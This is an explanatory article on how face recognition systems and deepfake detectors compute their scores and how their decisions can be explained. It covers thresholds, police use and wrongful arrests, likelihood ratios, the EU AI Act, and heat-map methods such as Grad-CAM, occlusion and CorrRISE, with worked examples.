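# Explaining the Decisions of Face Recognition Systems and Deepfake Detectors

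## What do face recognition systems and deepfake detectors compute?

A face recognition system computes how similar the faces in different photographs are, which helps someone decide whether they belong to the same person. A deepfake detector computes how likely an image or video of a face is to be forged. Both now rely on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules a person wrote. These networks give answers without reasons. Researchers in explainable face recognition and explainable deepfake detection try to find the reasons and check whether they are true.

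### From two photographs to one score

First, software finds the face in each photograph and marks a few landmarks on it. It then aligns the face by shifting, turning and scaling it so that the landmarks fall in roughly the same places every time. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a way of training face recognition networks, used five landmarks to produce a standard crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment puts the nose near the middle of almost every crop, which matters when judging explanations.

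The crop then goes through the network, which outputs a list of 512 numbers called an embedding, or a template in biometrics. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Training adjusts the network to make the arrows for photographs of one person point in nearly the same direction, and the arrows for different people point in different directions.

Deng and colleagues trained their network to classify photographs by person. One of their training sets held 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. During training, each person has a "centre", a direction of their own, and the network has to assign every photograph to the right one. ArcFace makes this harder by adding a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a photograph and its own person's centre. If that angle is 30 degrees, the margin cuts the photograph's score for that person from 0.87,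 the cosine of 30 degrees, to 0.52, while its scores for everyone else stay the same. To still give the right person the highest score, the network has to move the photograph much closer to its own centre than plain classification would require.

After training, developers discard the layer that holds the 85,000 centres and keep only the part that computes embeddings. The finished system therefore has no fixed list of people, and it can compare two faces even if neither was in its training data.

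The comparison itself is short enough to do by hand. Take embeddings of three numbers instead of 512, with A = (2, 1, 2) and B = (1, 2, 2) from two photographs of one woman, and C = (2, −2, 1) from a photograph of someone else. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cosine(A, B) = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

The numerator for A and B is the sum of the products of their matching entries: 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. The length of A is the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, which is 3, and B and C also have length 3. The cosine for A and B is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. For A and C, the sum is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, and the cosine is 4/9, or 0.44. If the system accepts cosines of 0.6 or higher, A matches B but not C. Doubling every number in B would not change its cosine with A, because the cosine depends only on direction.

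The score of 8/9 is the sum of 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, so the third entry contributes half of it. But the third entry doesn't correspond to the nose or any other nameable feature. The training objective depends only on angles, and rotating all the embeddings together would change their individual entries while leaving every cosine the same. The sum is easy to follow, but it doesn't show how the pixels were turned into embeddings, which is the step a person would want explained.

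### Thresholds and errors

*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) distinguishes two uses of the score. In verification, the system decides whether two images show the same person by comparing their score with a threshold, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the passport photograph. In identification, the system computes a score between one image, the probe, and every image in a gallery of known faces, then ranks the gallery images to find the most similar. Another image of the same person is a mate of the probe, and an image of a different person is a nonmate.

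A verification system's false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. It is useful for comparing systems, but people would rarely choose to run a system at that threshold. In a December 2019 annex on demographic differences, NIST (2019), the US standards institute, took a threshold that had produced 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons of mugshots from different people and applied it to all comparisons. NIST still compares algorithms by false non-match rate in its ongoing verification test, according to a March 2026 trade press report, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

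People, not the network, choose the threshold, so two organisations can run the same network on the same pair of photographs, get the same score and reach opposite decisions. A full explanation of a decision has to include both the score and the threshold.

In identification, some identity always ranks first, even if the person is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes the usual remedy, accepting the top-ranked identity only if its score clears a threshold. It proposes instead to look at where the other images of that identity fall in the ranking. NIST's one-to-many report of September 2019 uses "identification" only for searches with a threshold, and "investigation" for searches without one, where a human reviewer examines the candidates.

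The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test for the British police, shows the effect of moving the threshold. It covers 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not. The scores are on the vendor's own scale, so they are not cosines.

| Threshold | Mate in the gallery: search returned the mate first | No mate in the gallery: search returned somebody anyway |
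|---|---|---|
| 1,860 | 100% | 10% |
| 2,010 | 100% | 5% |
| 2,343 | 100% | 1% |
| 3,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 6,040 | 99% | 0% |
| 7,727 | 95% | 0% |
| 8,640 | 90% | 0% |

At thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981, the algorithm made no errors. However, the probes were mostly good photographs of 401 volunteers, and the laboratory notes that scores shift with image quality, so an operator may have to tune the threshold again. Photographs of two identical twins among the volunteers scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do, but the laboratory left these comparisons out of the error rates. Outside the error-free range, the same threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. For example, at a threshold of 7,727, the search found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

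Poor photographs are harder to match. NIST (2019) reported that, for at least 5% of images in the one-to-many test, the search often ranks the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human has to decide. If explanations help at all, I expect them to help in these cases.

### From one image to a verdict of forgery

There are three main kinds of face forgery. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head. Reenactment keeps the identity but changes the expression, so a politician can appear to mouth words she never spoke. In full generation, a model makes the whole picture, and the face belongs to no real person. In *Extracting deep local features to detect manipulated images of human faces*, Tarasiou and Zafeiriou (2019) designed a detector around traces in manipulated regions and tested it separately on fully generated faces.

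Much of the research on explaining detectors uses the dataset from *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019). It contains 1,000 genuine YouTube videos, screened for nearly front-facing, unobstructed faces. Running four forgery methods on them gave 4,000 fake videos and more than 1.8 million fake images. Two of the methods, FaceSwap and DeepFakes, swap faces. FaceSwap uses computer graphics to fit a 3D model to the face and blend it into the other video. DeepFakes, here a specific program though the name is now a general term, uses a pair of networks that share an encoder. The encoder learns to compress both people's faces, and each person has a separate decoder that rebuilds the face. To swap faces, the program compresses one person's face and rebuilds it with the other's decoder. The other two methods, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, are reenactment methods. In this dataset,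 NeuralTextures alters only the mouth region.

For every fake, the dataset includes a mask that marks the pixels the method changed. None of the four methods produces fully generated faces. The download page, Niessner Lab's *FaceForensics++*, also offers a second collection of manipulated scenes with actors, which Google and Jigsaw donated.

A typical detector is simpler than a face recognition system. Rössler and colleagues tracked the face in each frame, cropped a region around it 1.3 times its size, and fed the crop to XceptionNet, an existing image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with two outputs, one for "real" and one for "fake". A standard formula, the softmax, converts these outputs into probabilities. If the output for "fake" is 2 and the output for "real" is 0, the probability of forgery is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. This probability is calculated from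 the network's outputs, not from a measured frequency, so it doesn't guarantee that 88 of 100 images with this score are fakes. The detector classifies each frame separately, so classifying a whole video requires a rule for combining the results, such as averaging them.

With the crop, the detector classified 99.3% of images from uncompressed video correctly, compared with 82.0% when it received the whole frame. Heavy compression, of the sort that social networks apply, lowered these figures to 81.0% and 70.5%. Both the results and the forgeries date from 2019, so the figures don't measure how well current detectors perform. The human baseline is of more lasting interest, because people who cannot spot a forgery are poorly placed to judge an explanation of it. The 204 participants, mostly computer science students, classified 68.7% of uncompressed images and 58.7% of heavily compressed ones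 correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On NeuralTextures forgeries, they mostly did worse than guessing.

In the benchmark, Rössler and colleagues had the system output "fake" by default when the tracker failed to find a face. No region of the image could explain this output, because the classifier never ran.

### Why the two need different explanations

Most explanation methods for images were developed for classification, where they show which pixels raised the score for a class such as "dog". A face recognition system computes a match score for a pair of images. The same photograph of a man can get a high score with one image and a low score with another, and a scar that matters in one comparison may be out of view in the next. Lu and colleagues therefore ask for maps of both images, which should show the regions that are similar for the model if it accepts the pair, and the regions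 that are dissimilar if it rejects the pair. For identification, they ask for a map of each of the top few candidates, to show why these ranked above the rest. These maps can't be checked against a correct answer, because two photographs of one person don't come with a mask that marks the similar regions.

For a forgery, there is often a mask marking the part of the image that was changed. Deepfake researchers can check explanations against this mask, which face recognition lacks. But the mask is easy to misuse, because an explanation is supposed to show what the detector used, which may differ from what the forger changed. A detector might rely on the seam where the new face meets the old skin, or on a compression trace that is more common in the fake videos. A correct explanation would then mark only a small part of the mask or miss it entirely. For a fully generated face, the mask would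 cover the whole image and be uninformative.

The verdict "real" is also awkward to explain with a map. In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) point out that a map for a genuine image marks only certain regions as unaltered, when a user would expect the whole image to be. They therefore explain only the fakes that the detector caught. That seems reasonable for a user who wants clues about tampering, but it leaves out people whose genuine videos are wrongly flagged.

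### Four kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is the heat map, an image that marks how much each region contributed to the output. Black-box methods for making heat maps need only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods need its weights and activations. Another approach is to build the model so that a person can see how it produced the score. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) describes a recent example. Lu and colleagues argue that such models need special training, so they can't help someone explain a system that a third party has already deployed.

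Written explanations are newer. They come mostly from multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) is one of several attempts to apply these models to face matching. The fourth kind of explanation is based on features the network has learned internally. One way to find them is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. An internal feature might respond to beards or blur, and could help a researcher understand the model in general as well as a single decision.

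### Faithful, plausible, useful

People want at least three things from an explanation, and arguments about whether a method "works" often confuse them. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Usefulness is whether it helps someone make better decisions, for instance whether an officer accepts fewer wrong matches with the explanation than with only the score.

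A method could ignore the model and always paint the same warm blob over the centre of the face. Because face images are aligned, the blob would land on the nose and the inner corners of the eyes every time. The map would look quite plausible, since most people think these features make a face recognisable, but it would not be faithful, because the method would produce the same map for a different network or one with random weights. An officer comparing one right and one wrong candidate would also get the same map for both. It couldn't help her choose, and it might make her more confident in whichever she had already picked.

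Face recognition networks may well rely on the centre of the face much of the time. If so, a map that just shows a blob there will often be roughly right by chance, and it could score fairly well on a loose test of faithfulness.

Suppose the system matches two different men because both wear the same heavy black glasses, and the explanation method produces a map that highlights the glasses. The map is faithful because it shows what led to the match, although many people would call it wrong since glasses are not part of a face. It could also be the most useful map of all, because it gives the officer a reason to throw out the match.

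A written explanation such as "both men have a mole on the left cheek" is grounded if the mole is there in both photographs. A reader can check this by looking at the photographs, but looking will not show whether the mole affected the score.

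## Who needs an explanation, and what must it tell them?

A developer, a detective and a defendant may want to know different things about the same match. The developer wants to find faults in the model. If a faithful heat map shows that the model is making false matches because both people wear glasses, she can add training photographs of people with and without glasses. She also has the network's weights and thousands of other pairs to test her ideas on, so she can accept an explanation that takes an hour to compute and that only a specialist can read.

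Most other users have none of this. A police officer with a list of candidates has to decide whether any is worth pursuing and what to check next. A forensic examiner has to judge how strongly two images support the view that they show the same person, then defend that opinion against another expert. A court needs to know how often similar results are wrong more than how the network works. Someone the system has wrongly flagged needs to know which photograph the police searched with, who looked at the result, and what other evidence the police had, in order to contest it.

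A moderator has to decide whether to remove a suspect video, label it or leave it up, usually with many more waiting. A journalist can take longer, and probably benefits most from a clue she can check without the detector, such as a frame where the edge of the face slides against the hair. Both also need to know whether the detector works on videos like theirs. Heavy compression made Rössler and colleagues' detector much less accurate, for example, and a heat map over the mouth wouldn't show that.

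### Police searches in Britain

In a retrospective search, police take an image of a suspect from CCTV, a phone or social media and compare it with photographs of known people. The Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software lists the most similar images, an operator verifies the matches, and the investigating officer receives them. By then both the software and a colleague have picked out the candidate, which may make the match look more certain than it is.

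HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined these searches in 2026. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors as calling the results "intelligence rather than evidence". The inspectors also found a small number of cases where officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action as a result.

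A Home Office survey of 779 database users supports this. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that nearly two-thirds of users could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Roughly a third of officers did not know that a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the exact shares may be off. The inspectors also found that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches, so the officers who request them more often probably understand the results less well.

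The inspection followed a dispute about bias. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's algorithm, at the threshold then in use, returned more false positives for some demographic groups. According to Biometric Update, police chiefs then raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches, but lowered it again in November 2024 after forces complained about the operational effect. The UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* recorded that policing was "confident" that training, processes and operational practices protected the public from the bias, but the inspectors' findings on training give reason to doubt this.

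They could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. This is only weak evidence that it hadn't, because few forces had kept the records that would show it. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. According to police chiefs' figures reported by LBC, two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none.

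Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, cites two earlier British cases. Police held Alvi Choudhury for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden ended up in court. The group complains that officers treat a match as real evidence "rather than a probability score". The complaint is fair, but a similarity score isn't a probability either, and the difference matters in the American case below.

An explanation of the score probably would not have helped the British investigators much. An officer who believes that a match identifies the suspect is likely to take a heat map of matching eyes and noses as further proof. These officers did not understand what a match is, and they were not in the habit of looking for other evidence before acting on one.

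### An "85 percent match" in Florida

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store car park, then learned that it was stolen. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, which draws on local television reporting, facial recognition software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for the seller in surveillance footage. Police arrested Richardson, although he lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told reporters that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

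The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor. Reason found only one other investigative step, a photo lineup that investigators showed to the witness and his brother.

A lineup after a facial recognition search is weaker evidence than it looks. In a lawsuit for another man, Robert Dillon, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains that a false match "will, by algorithmic design, resemble the actual perpetrator". Police then choose the other photographs in the lineup for their resemblance to the candidate, not the perpetrator. The witness remembers the perpetrator's face, and the candidate may be the only person in the lineup whom a computer picked for resembling it.

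Dillon's case also began with a search by the Jacksonville sheriff's office. Police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach arrested him in August 2024 over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. In his side's account, given in ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, the warrant rested on a possible match from grainy surveillance photographs and one restaurant employee's choice from a lineup. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, that Dillon had told police he had never been to the town, and that a search of licence plate readers found no sign of his car near the restaurant. The defendants in ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) include the sheriff and the officer who swore the warrant affidavit. These are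 Dillon's allegations, not a court's findings.

A faithful heat map would probably not have helped Richardson. If he resembles the seller, it would have marked the parts of the face where they look alike, and a detective might have found that persuasive. It could have helped if the match had rested on something irrelevant, like a cap or a shadow, but nothing in the published accounts suggests this. The time cards were much better evidence than any explanation of the score. If Dillon's lawyers are right, police in his case had already collected the facts that pointed away from him.

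### Four levels of explanation

Neither case means that explanations are useless to the police, but it does matter what they explain. Luuk Spreeuwers, a biometrics researcher at the University of Twente, divided the explanation of biometric recognition into four levels in a talk in March 2026, which the European Association for Biometrics' *Norwegian Biometrics Laboratory Annual Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises:

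1. **Reference and calibration:** how well the system performs in the relevant circumstances compared with other systems, which takes extensive testing to find out. Spreeuwers put the likelihood ratios of forensic science here.
2. **Features:** which characteristics point to the decision, such as facial proportions, or minutiae, the points where fingerprint ridges end or fork.
3. **Data:** what the system is looking at and how it was captured. This is harder to grasp for vein patterns, say, than for faces.
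4. **Mechanisms:** how the trained model works inside. An explanation at this level accounts for how a system functions, not for a single decision.

Heat maps and written explanations of a match are mostly about features, and sparse autoencoders are mostly about mechanisms. Most of what the British investigators didn't know was about calibration, which can be measured without access to the inside of the network. Someone has to test the system on suitable images and tell the officers the results.

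Another talk at the same workshop dealt with grainy photographs, which are a problem of data. Subodh Raj of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology works on explaining image quality scores, which predict whether a photograph is good enough for recognition. His group trained a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the original, on standard quality attributes. They kept the attributes that pushed the score consistently in one direction, because an explanation is hard to trust if the same attribute raises the score of one photograph and lowers the score of another. According to the European Association for Biometrics, this made the explanations more reliable without making the predictions less accurate. An officer who learned before a search that the photograph was too poor to support a match could look for a better one or treat any matches with suspicion.

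### What a score is worth

The likelihood ratio is an alternative to the heat map that measures how much the score for two images should change someone's mind, without explaining why they got that score. It is how many times more probable that score is if the images show the same person than if they show different people.

To calculate it, a laboratory first scores many pairs of photographs whose identities it knows. It then draws two curves, one for the scores of same-person pairs and one for the scores of different-person pairs, each with an area of 1 underneath. The height of a curve at a given score is called the density. Suppose that at the score in question the density is 2.0 for same-person pairs and 0.02 for different-person pairs. In a band of scores 0.01 wide around that point, there would be about 2% of the same-person pairs and 0.02% of the different-person pairs. The ratio is:

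likelihood ratio = 2.0 / 0.02 = 100

A ratio of 100 doesn't mean that the match is 99% certain. It multiplies whatever odds the other evidence supports:

odds after the score = likelihood ratio × odds before the score

If the culprit could be any of about 10,000 people and nothing else singles out the candidate, the odds that he is the culprit are 1 to 10,000 before the score. The score multiplies those odds by 100, raising them to 1 to 100, so he is still almost certainly innocent. If other evidence had already brought the odds to 1 to 10, the same score would raise them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The two results differ only because of the other evidence.

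This is also why Richardson's 85% is misleading. Vendors use their own scoring scales, and a score of 85 out of 100 does not mean an 85% chance that the two people are the same. Even a calibrated score has to be combined with the odds before the search, which were low for a man who lived 400 miles away. In a big gallery, strangers often look very alike. At the rate in NIST's test, 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, comparing one probe with 16.5 million records would give about 495 false matches, though British police don't necessarily use a threshold with that error rate.

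A lineup is weaker evidence when the police found the suspect by searching for lookalikes. In an invented example, witnesses pick the real culprit out of a lineup 60% of the time and an innocent suspect 10% of the time, so a pick has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the suspect came from a search for lookalikes, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time even when he is innocent, and the ratio falls to 1.5. A detective who multiplies 100 by 6 instead of 1.5 counts much of the same resemblance twice.

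A likelihood ratio can mislead if the two curves come from unsuitable pairs of images. Curves from sharp passport photographs are a poor guide to a blurred frame from a car park. The comparison population matters too. If the different-person density is 0.2 instead of 0.02 when the pairs are limited to people of the suspect's sex, age and ethnicity, the ratio drops from 100 to 10, and the odds in the first example become 1 to 1,000. A faithful heat map could help a forensic examiner choose the pairs. If it shows that the score depends on heavy black glasses, she knows she needs curves from pairs in which both people wear such glasses, and that the ratio from ordinary pairs is probably too high.

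Likelihood ratios also measure the strength of the evidence, which the wording of an explanation alone does not. Some researchers have tried to attach these ratios to language models' explanations.

### Comparing faces feature by feature

Forensic examiners traditionally explain a comparison in terms of facial features. The best-known guidelines come from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a body of practitioners that recommends morphological analysis. The examiner works through a standard list of facial components, including the hairline, brows, eyes, nose, mouth, ears and jaw, as well as scars and moles. She describes the shape and details of each in both images, notes where they agree and differ, and considers whether lighting, angle, expression, ageing or image quality could account for the differences. A second examiner then reviews the conclusion. FISWG discourages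 identifying people by measuring distances between points on the face, because changing the camera angle or lens can alter the measurements.

This method is useful because others can check it. If the examiner reports a notch in the left ear in both images, the defence expert can look for the notch. In the terms of the previous section, the explanation is grounded. However, it explains the examiner's own opinion. She may form that opinion without knowing what the software used, so her explanation cannot be a faithful account of the software's score, and nobody should present it as one. It is useful as a second opinion, though not a fully independent one if she knows that the software has already picked this candidate.

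The method lacks a good way to turn features into numbers. A notched ear is strong evidence if one person in 10,000 has one and weak evidence if one in 20 does, but examiners seldom have reliable figures for how common a feature is. They also cannot simply multiply the figures they do have, because features often occur together. For example, a receding hairline and deep forehead lines are both more common in older men. Examiners therefore tend to state their conclusions in words, as degrees of support. A likelihood ratio from a tested system has the opposite problem. A court can see how much weight it deserves, provided that the test pairs were suitable, but the ratio does not identify any facial feature that the other side could check.

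### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, legally entitles some of these users to information, though it doesn't apply to police in Britain or Florida. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. The list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. This covers a retrospective police search but not a passport gate that only confirms a claimed identity, because the biometrics entry exempts verification.

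Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. On a natural reading, a provider could comply by supplying good test results and clear guidance, without producing heat maps.

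Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output). For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Even with this check, a lookalike can fool both people if they compare the same two photographs. Article 26, on deployers, addresses what went wrong in Florida more directly, because it forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of a retrospective search.

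Article 86 lets people ask the deployer of most Annex III systems for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. EU or national law can restrict this right. To give a man in Richardson's position a good answer, the deployer would tell him that a search had produced his name, what the detective did with it and what else supported the arrest. The deployer would not have to tell him which parts of his face raised the score.

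The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that year, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Deepfake detectors are a less certain case. Annex III also lists systems intended for police to evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution, which seems clearly to include a detector that police buy to decide whether a video exhibit is genuine. The Commission's 2021 proposal had a separate item for police deepfake detection, which the final Act omits. The omission doesn't exempt a detector intended to assess evidence, because the item would have covered police detectors whatever their purpose, but it may mean that lawmakers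 wanted to leave detectors out. A vendor might also argue that a first screening of videos falls under the Act's exceptions for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

Whether Articles 13 and 86 of the Act apply depends largely on the use the provider intended. A detector sold to newsrooms or social media platforms is not on the high-risk list, so a journalist or moderator who uses one has no right to information under Article 13, and a person whose genuine video it flags has no right to an explanation under Article 86. If police use the same detector to assess evidence, they may change its purpose enough to make it high-risk. The Act would then treat the police as the provider and require them to supply the information that the vendor did not have to.

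## How is a match between two faces turned into a heat map?

Grad-CAM, a common way to make heat maps, shows why an image classifier gave a high score to a class such as "dog". It works on the last convolutional layer of the network, whose output is a coarse grid of, say, 7 by 7 cells, with hundreds of numbers called channels in each cell. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the "dog" score for each channel, meaning how much the score would change if the channel's value rose slightly. It averages each channel's gradient over the grid and uses the average as a weight:

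value of a cell = sum over channels of (average gradient of the channel × value of the channel in that cell)

It then stretches the grid to the size of the image.

A trained face recognition system has no class scores, and it produces a similarity score only when it compares two faces. Researchers can start from that score instead, as Lu and colleagues did to try Grad-CAM on faces, but *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) describes two further problems. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the grid, which suits classifiers that also average the channel itself before computing class scores. Face recognition networks keep the cells separate, so a channel may raise the similarity score in one cell and lower it in another, and the average hides both effects.

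The other problem is that stretching the map is only accurate if each cell depends on just the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this on a profile photograph by finding the pixels that influenced each cell in the top row. In a 34-layer network, these pixels were mostly near the cell. In networks of 50 and 101 layers, the top cells depended on pixels in the centre of the face, so a stretched map could highlight the forehead when the information came from the nose.

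### Similar if accepted, dissimilar if rejected

The first section's definition of a good map comes from *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023). Such a map shows the similar regions of an accepted pair and the dissimilar regions of a rejected one. Similarity here depends on how the model compares the faces, so two noses that look alike to a person can still push the embeddings apart. A map of one face alone doesn't meet this definition, because the features that make a face distinctive may not be the ones it shares with a particular second face.

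In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) use three images: a probe, a mate showing the same person, and a nonmate showing someone else. Their maps mark the regions that make the probe more similar to the mate and less similar to the nonmate. They chose this design because maps made from only two images almost always highlight the eyes and nose, which doesn't help explain why the system matched the probe to one person rather than a lookalike. In *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) object that the system scores each pair independently, and that the regions where the probe most resembles the mate may not be those where it least resembles the nonmate.

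The better definition depends on the use. A passport gate checks whether the similarity score of one pair of images passes a threshold, so any third image would be an arbitrary choice. A detective who wants to know why one candidate outranked another already has three images, the one she searched with and the two candidates.

### Covering the face patch by patch

The simplest black-box method covers part of a face and measures how the score changes. Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, slide a square patch over the 112 by 112 pixel crop in steps of 5 pixels and compute a new embedding at each position. They work with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. If covering the nose increases the distance, the nose was helping the match and counts as similar. If covering it reduces the distance, it counts as dissimilar.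 With N patch positions, the value of a pixel is:

(1/N) × sum, over the patches that cover the pixel, of (distance with the patch − original distance)

The method repeats this with patches 7, 14 and 28 pixels wide and averages the three maps, giving less weight to the larger patches. The three sizes require 441, 361 and 256 positions respectively, for a total of 1,058 embeddings per image and 2,116 for the pair.

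The formula is biased towards the middle of the crop because it divides by the number of all patch positions rather than the number that cover the pixel. Only one patch of the largest size covers the top left corner, while at least 25 cover any pixel near the centre. The centre would therefore come out much brighter even if every patch changed the distance equally.

Knoche and Rigoll tried three ways of comparing two images using a patch to cover parts of them. The first compares each covered version of one image with every covered version of the other and averages the results. The second compares each covered version of one image with the uncovered other image. The third puts the patch in the same place on both images. These methods can produce different maps for the same pair. The third works best for frontal, well-aligned faces, because in a profile view the same pixels may show an ear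 in one image and an eye in the other.

The size and color of the patch also affect the heat map. Small patches reveal details that large ones miss, and black patches gave weaker maps than grey, white or noisy ones. Zhang and Günther point out that a patch not only removes information but also adds sharp edges, which the network may treat as features.

Knoche and Rigoll give a confidence score along with the map. They sort pairs with known identities into 400 bins by distance, find the share of same-person pairs in each bin, and fit a smooth S-shaped curve, c(d), to the shares. The confidence at distance d is c(d) if the system accepts the pair and 1 − c(d) if the system rejects the pair.

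They interpret this as the probability that the decision is correct, which holds only if real cases contain the same proportion of same-person pairs as the test set. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), one of their datasets, has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. In the earlier example with a likelihood ratio of 100, the densities were 2.0 and 0.02, so an evenly mixed dataset would give a confidence of 2.0 / 2.02, or 99%. For a suspect who was one of 10,000 possible culprits before the search, the same score left about a 1% probability that the suspect was the culprit.

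### Random masks

RISE, a method for explaining classifiers, applies random masks to the image, each hiding many parts at once. It records the probability the classifier gives to the class for each masked image, then adds up the masks, weighted by these probabilities. Regions that tend to be visible when the probability is high end up bright in the heat map. Lu and Ebrahimi adapted RISE to faces by using the similarity score as the weight. They mask one image, compare it with the other, unmasked image, and repeat this 1,000 times by default.

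CorrRISE, introduced by Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, uses the same masked images but replaces the weighted sum with a correlation. For each pixel, it computes the Pearson correlation across all the masks between the pixel's visibility and the score. Positive correlations go on the similarity map and negative ones on the dissimilarity map.

Suppose a face has only four regions and each of six masks shows two of them:

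| Visible regions | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Eyes and nose | 0.70 |
| Eyes and mouth | 0.60 |
| Eyes and jaw | 0.55 |
| Nose and mouth | 0.40 |
| Nose and jaw | 0.35 |
| Mouth and jaw | 0.25 |

The three masks that show the eyes have an average score of 0.62, and the three that hide them average 0.33. When a region is visible in exactly half the masks, its correlation is half the difference between these averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The standard deviation is 0.155, so the correlation for the eyes is 0.142 / 0.155, or about 0.92.

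| Region | Average score when visible | Average score when hidden | RISE sum | CorrRISE correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| Nose | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Mouth | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.25 | −0.38 |
| Jaw | 0.38 | 0.57 | 1.15 | −0.59 |

Both methods rank the regions in the same order, but CorrRISE would wrongly put the mouth and jaw on the dissimilarity map. In this example, the eyes add 0.45 to the score, the nose 0.25, the mouth 0.15 and the jaw 0.10, so every region helps the match. The jaw gets a negative correlation because each mask shows exactly two regions, so showing the jaw means hiding something that helps more. For the same reason, the four correlations sum to zero, and a negative value here means only that the region helps less than average.

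Whether this happens in practice depends on how CorrRISE draws its masks. The 2023 version used 500 masks, each with ten patches of 30 by 30 pixels that dimmed the image by random amounts. In the 2024 version, Lu and colleagues switched to black patches, which mostly worked better, and to 1,000 masks. The patches can overlap, so the visible area varies from mask to mask and the correlations needn't sum to zero. But there are always ten patches, and each one that lands on the background leaves more of the face visible. Masks that hide more of the background therefore tend to produce higher scores, which gives the background a negative correlation even if the network ignores it.

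This probably explains a pattern in the published maps. Lu and colleagues note that the dissimilar regions in matching pairs are often irrelevant background or things like hats. Zhang and Günther saw the same with CorrRISE, and they call it incorrect to highlight background that has no influence on the embedding. A simple check is to hide only the suspicious region. In the example, hiding the jaw alone would lower the score from 0.95 to 0.85, which shows that the jaw was raising the score.

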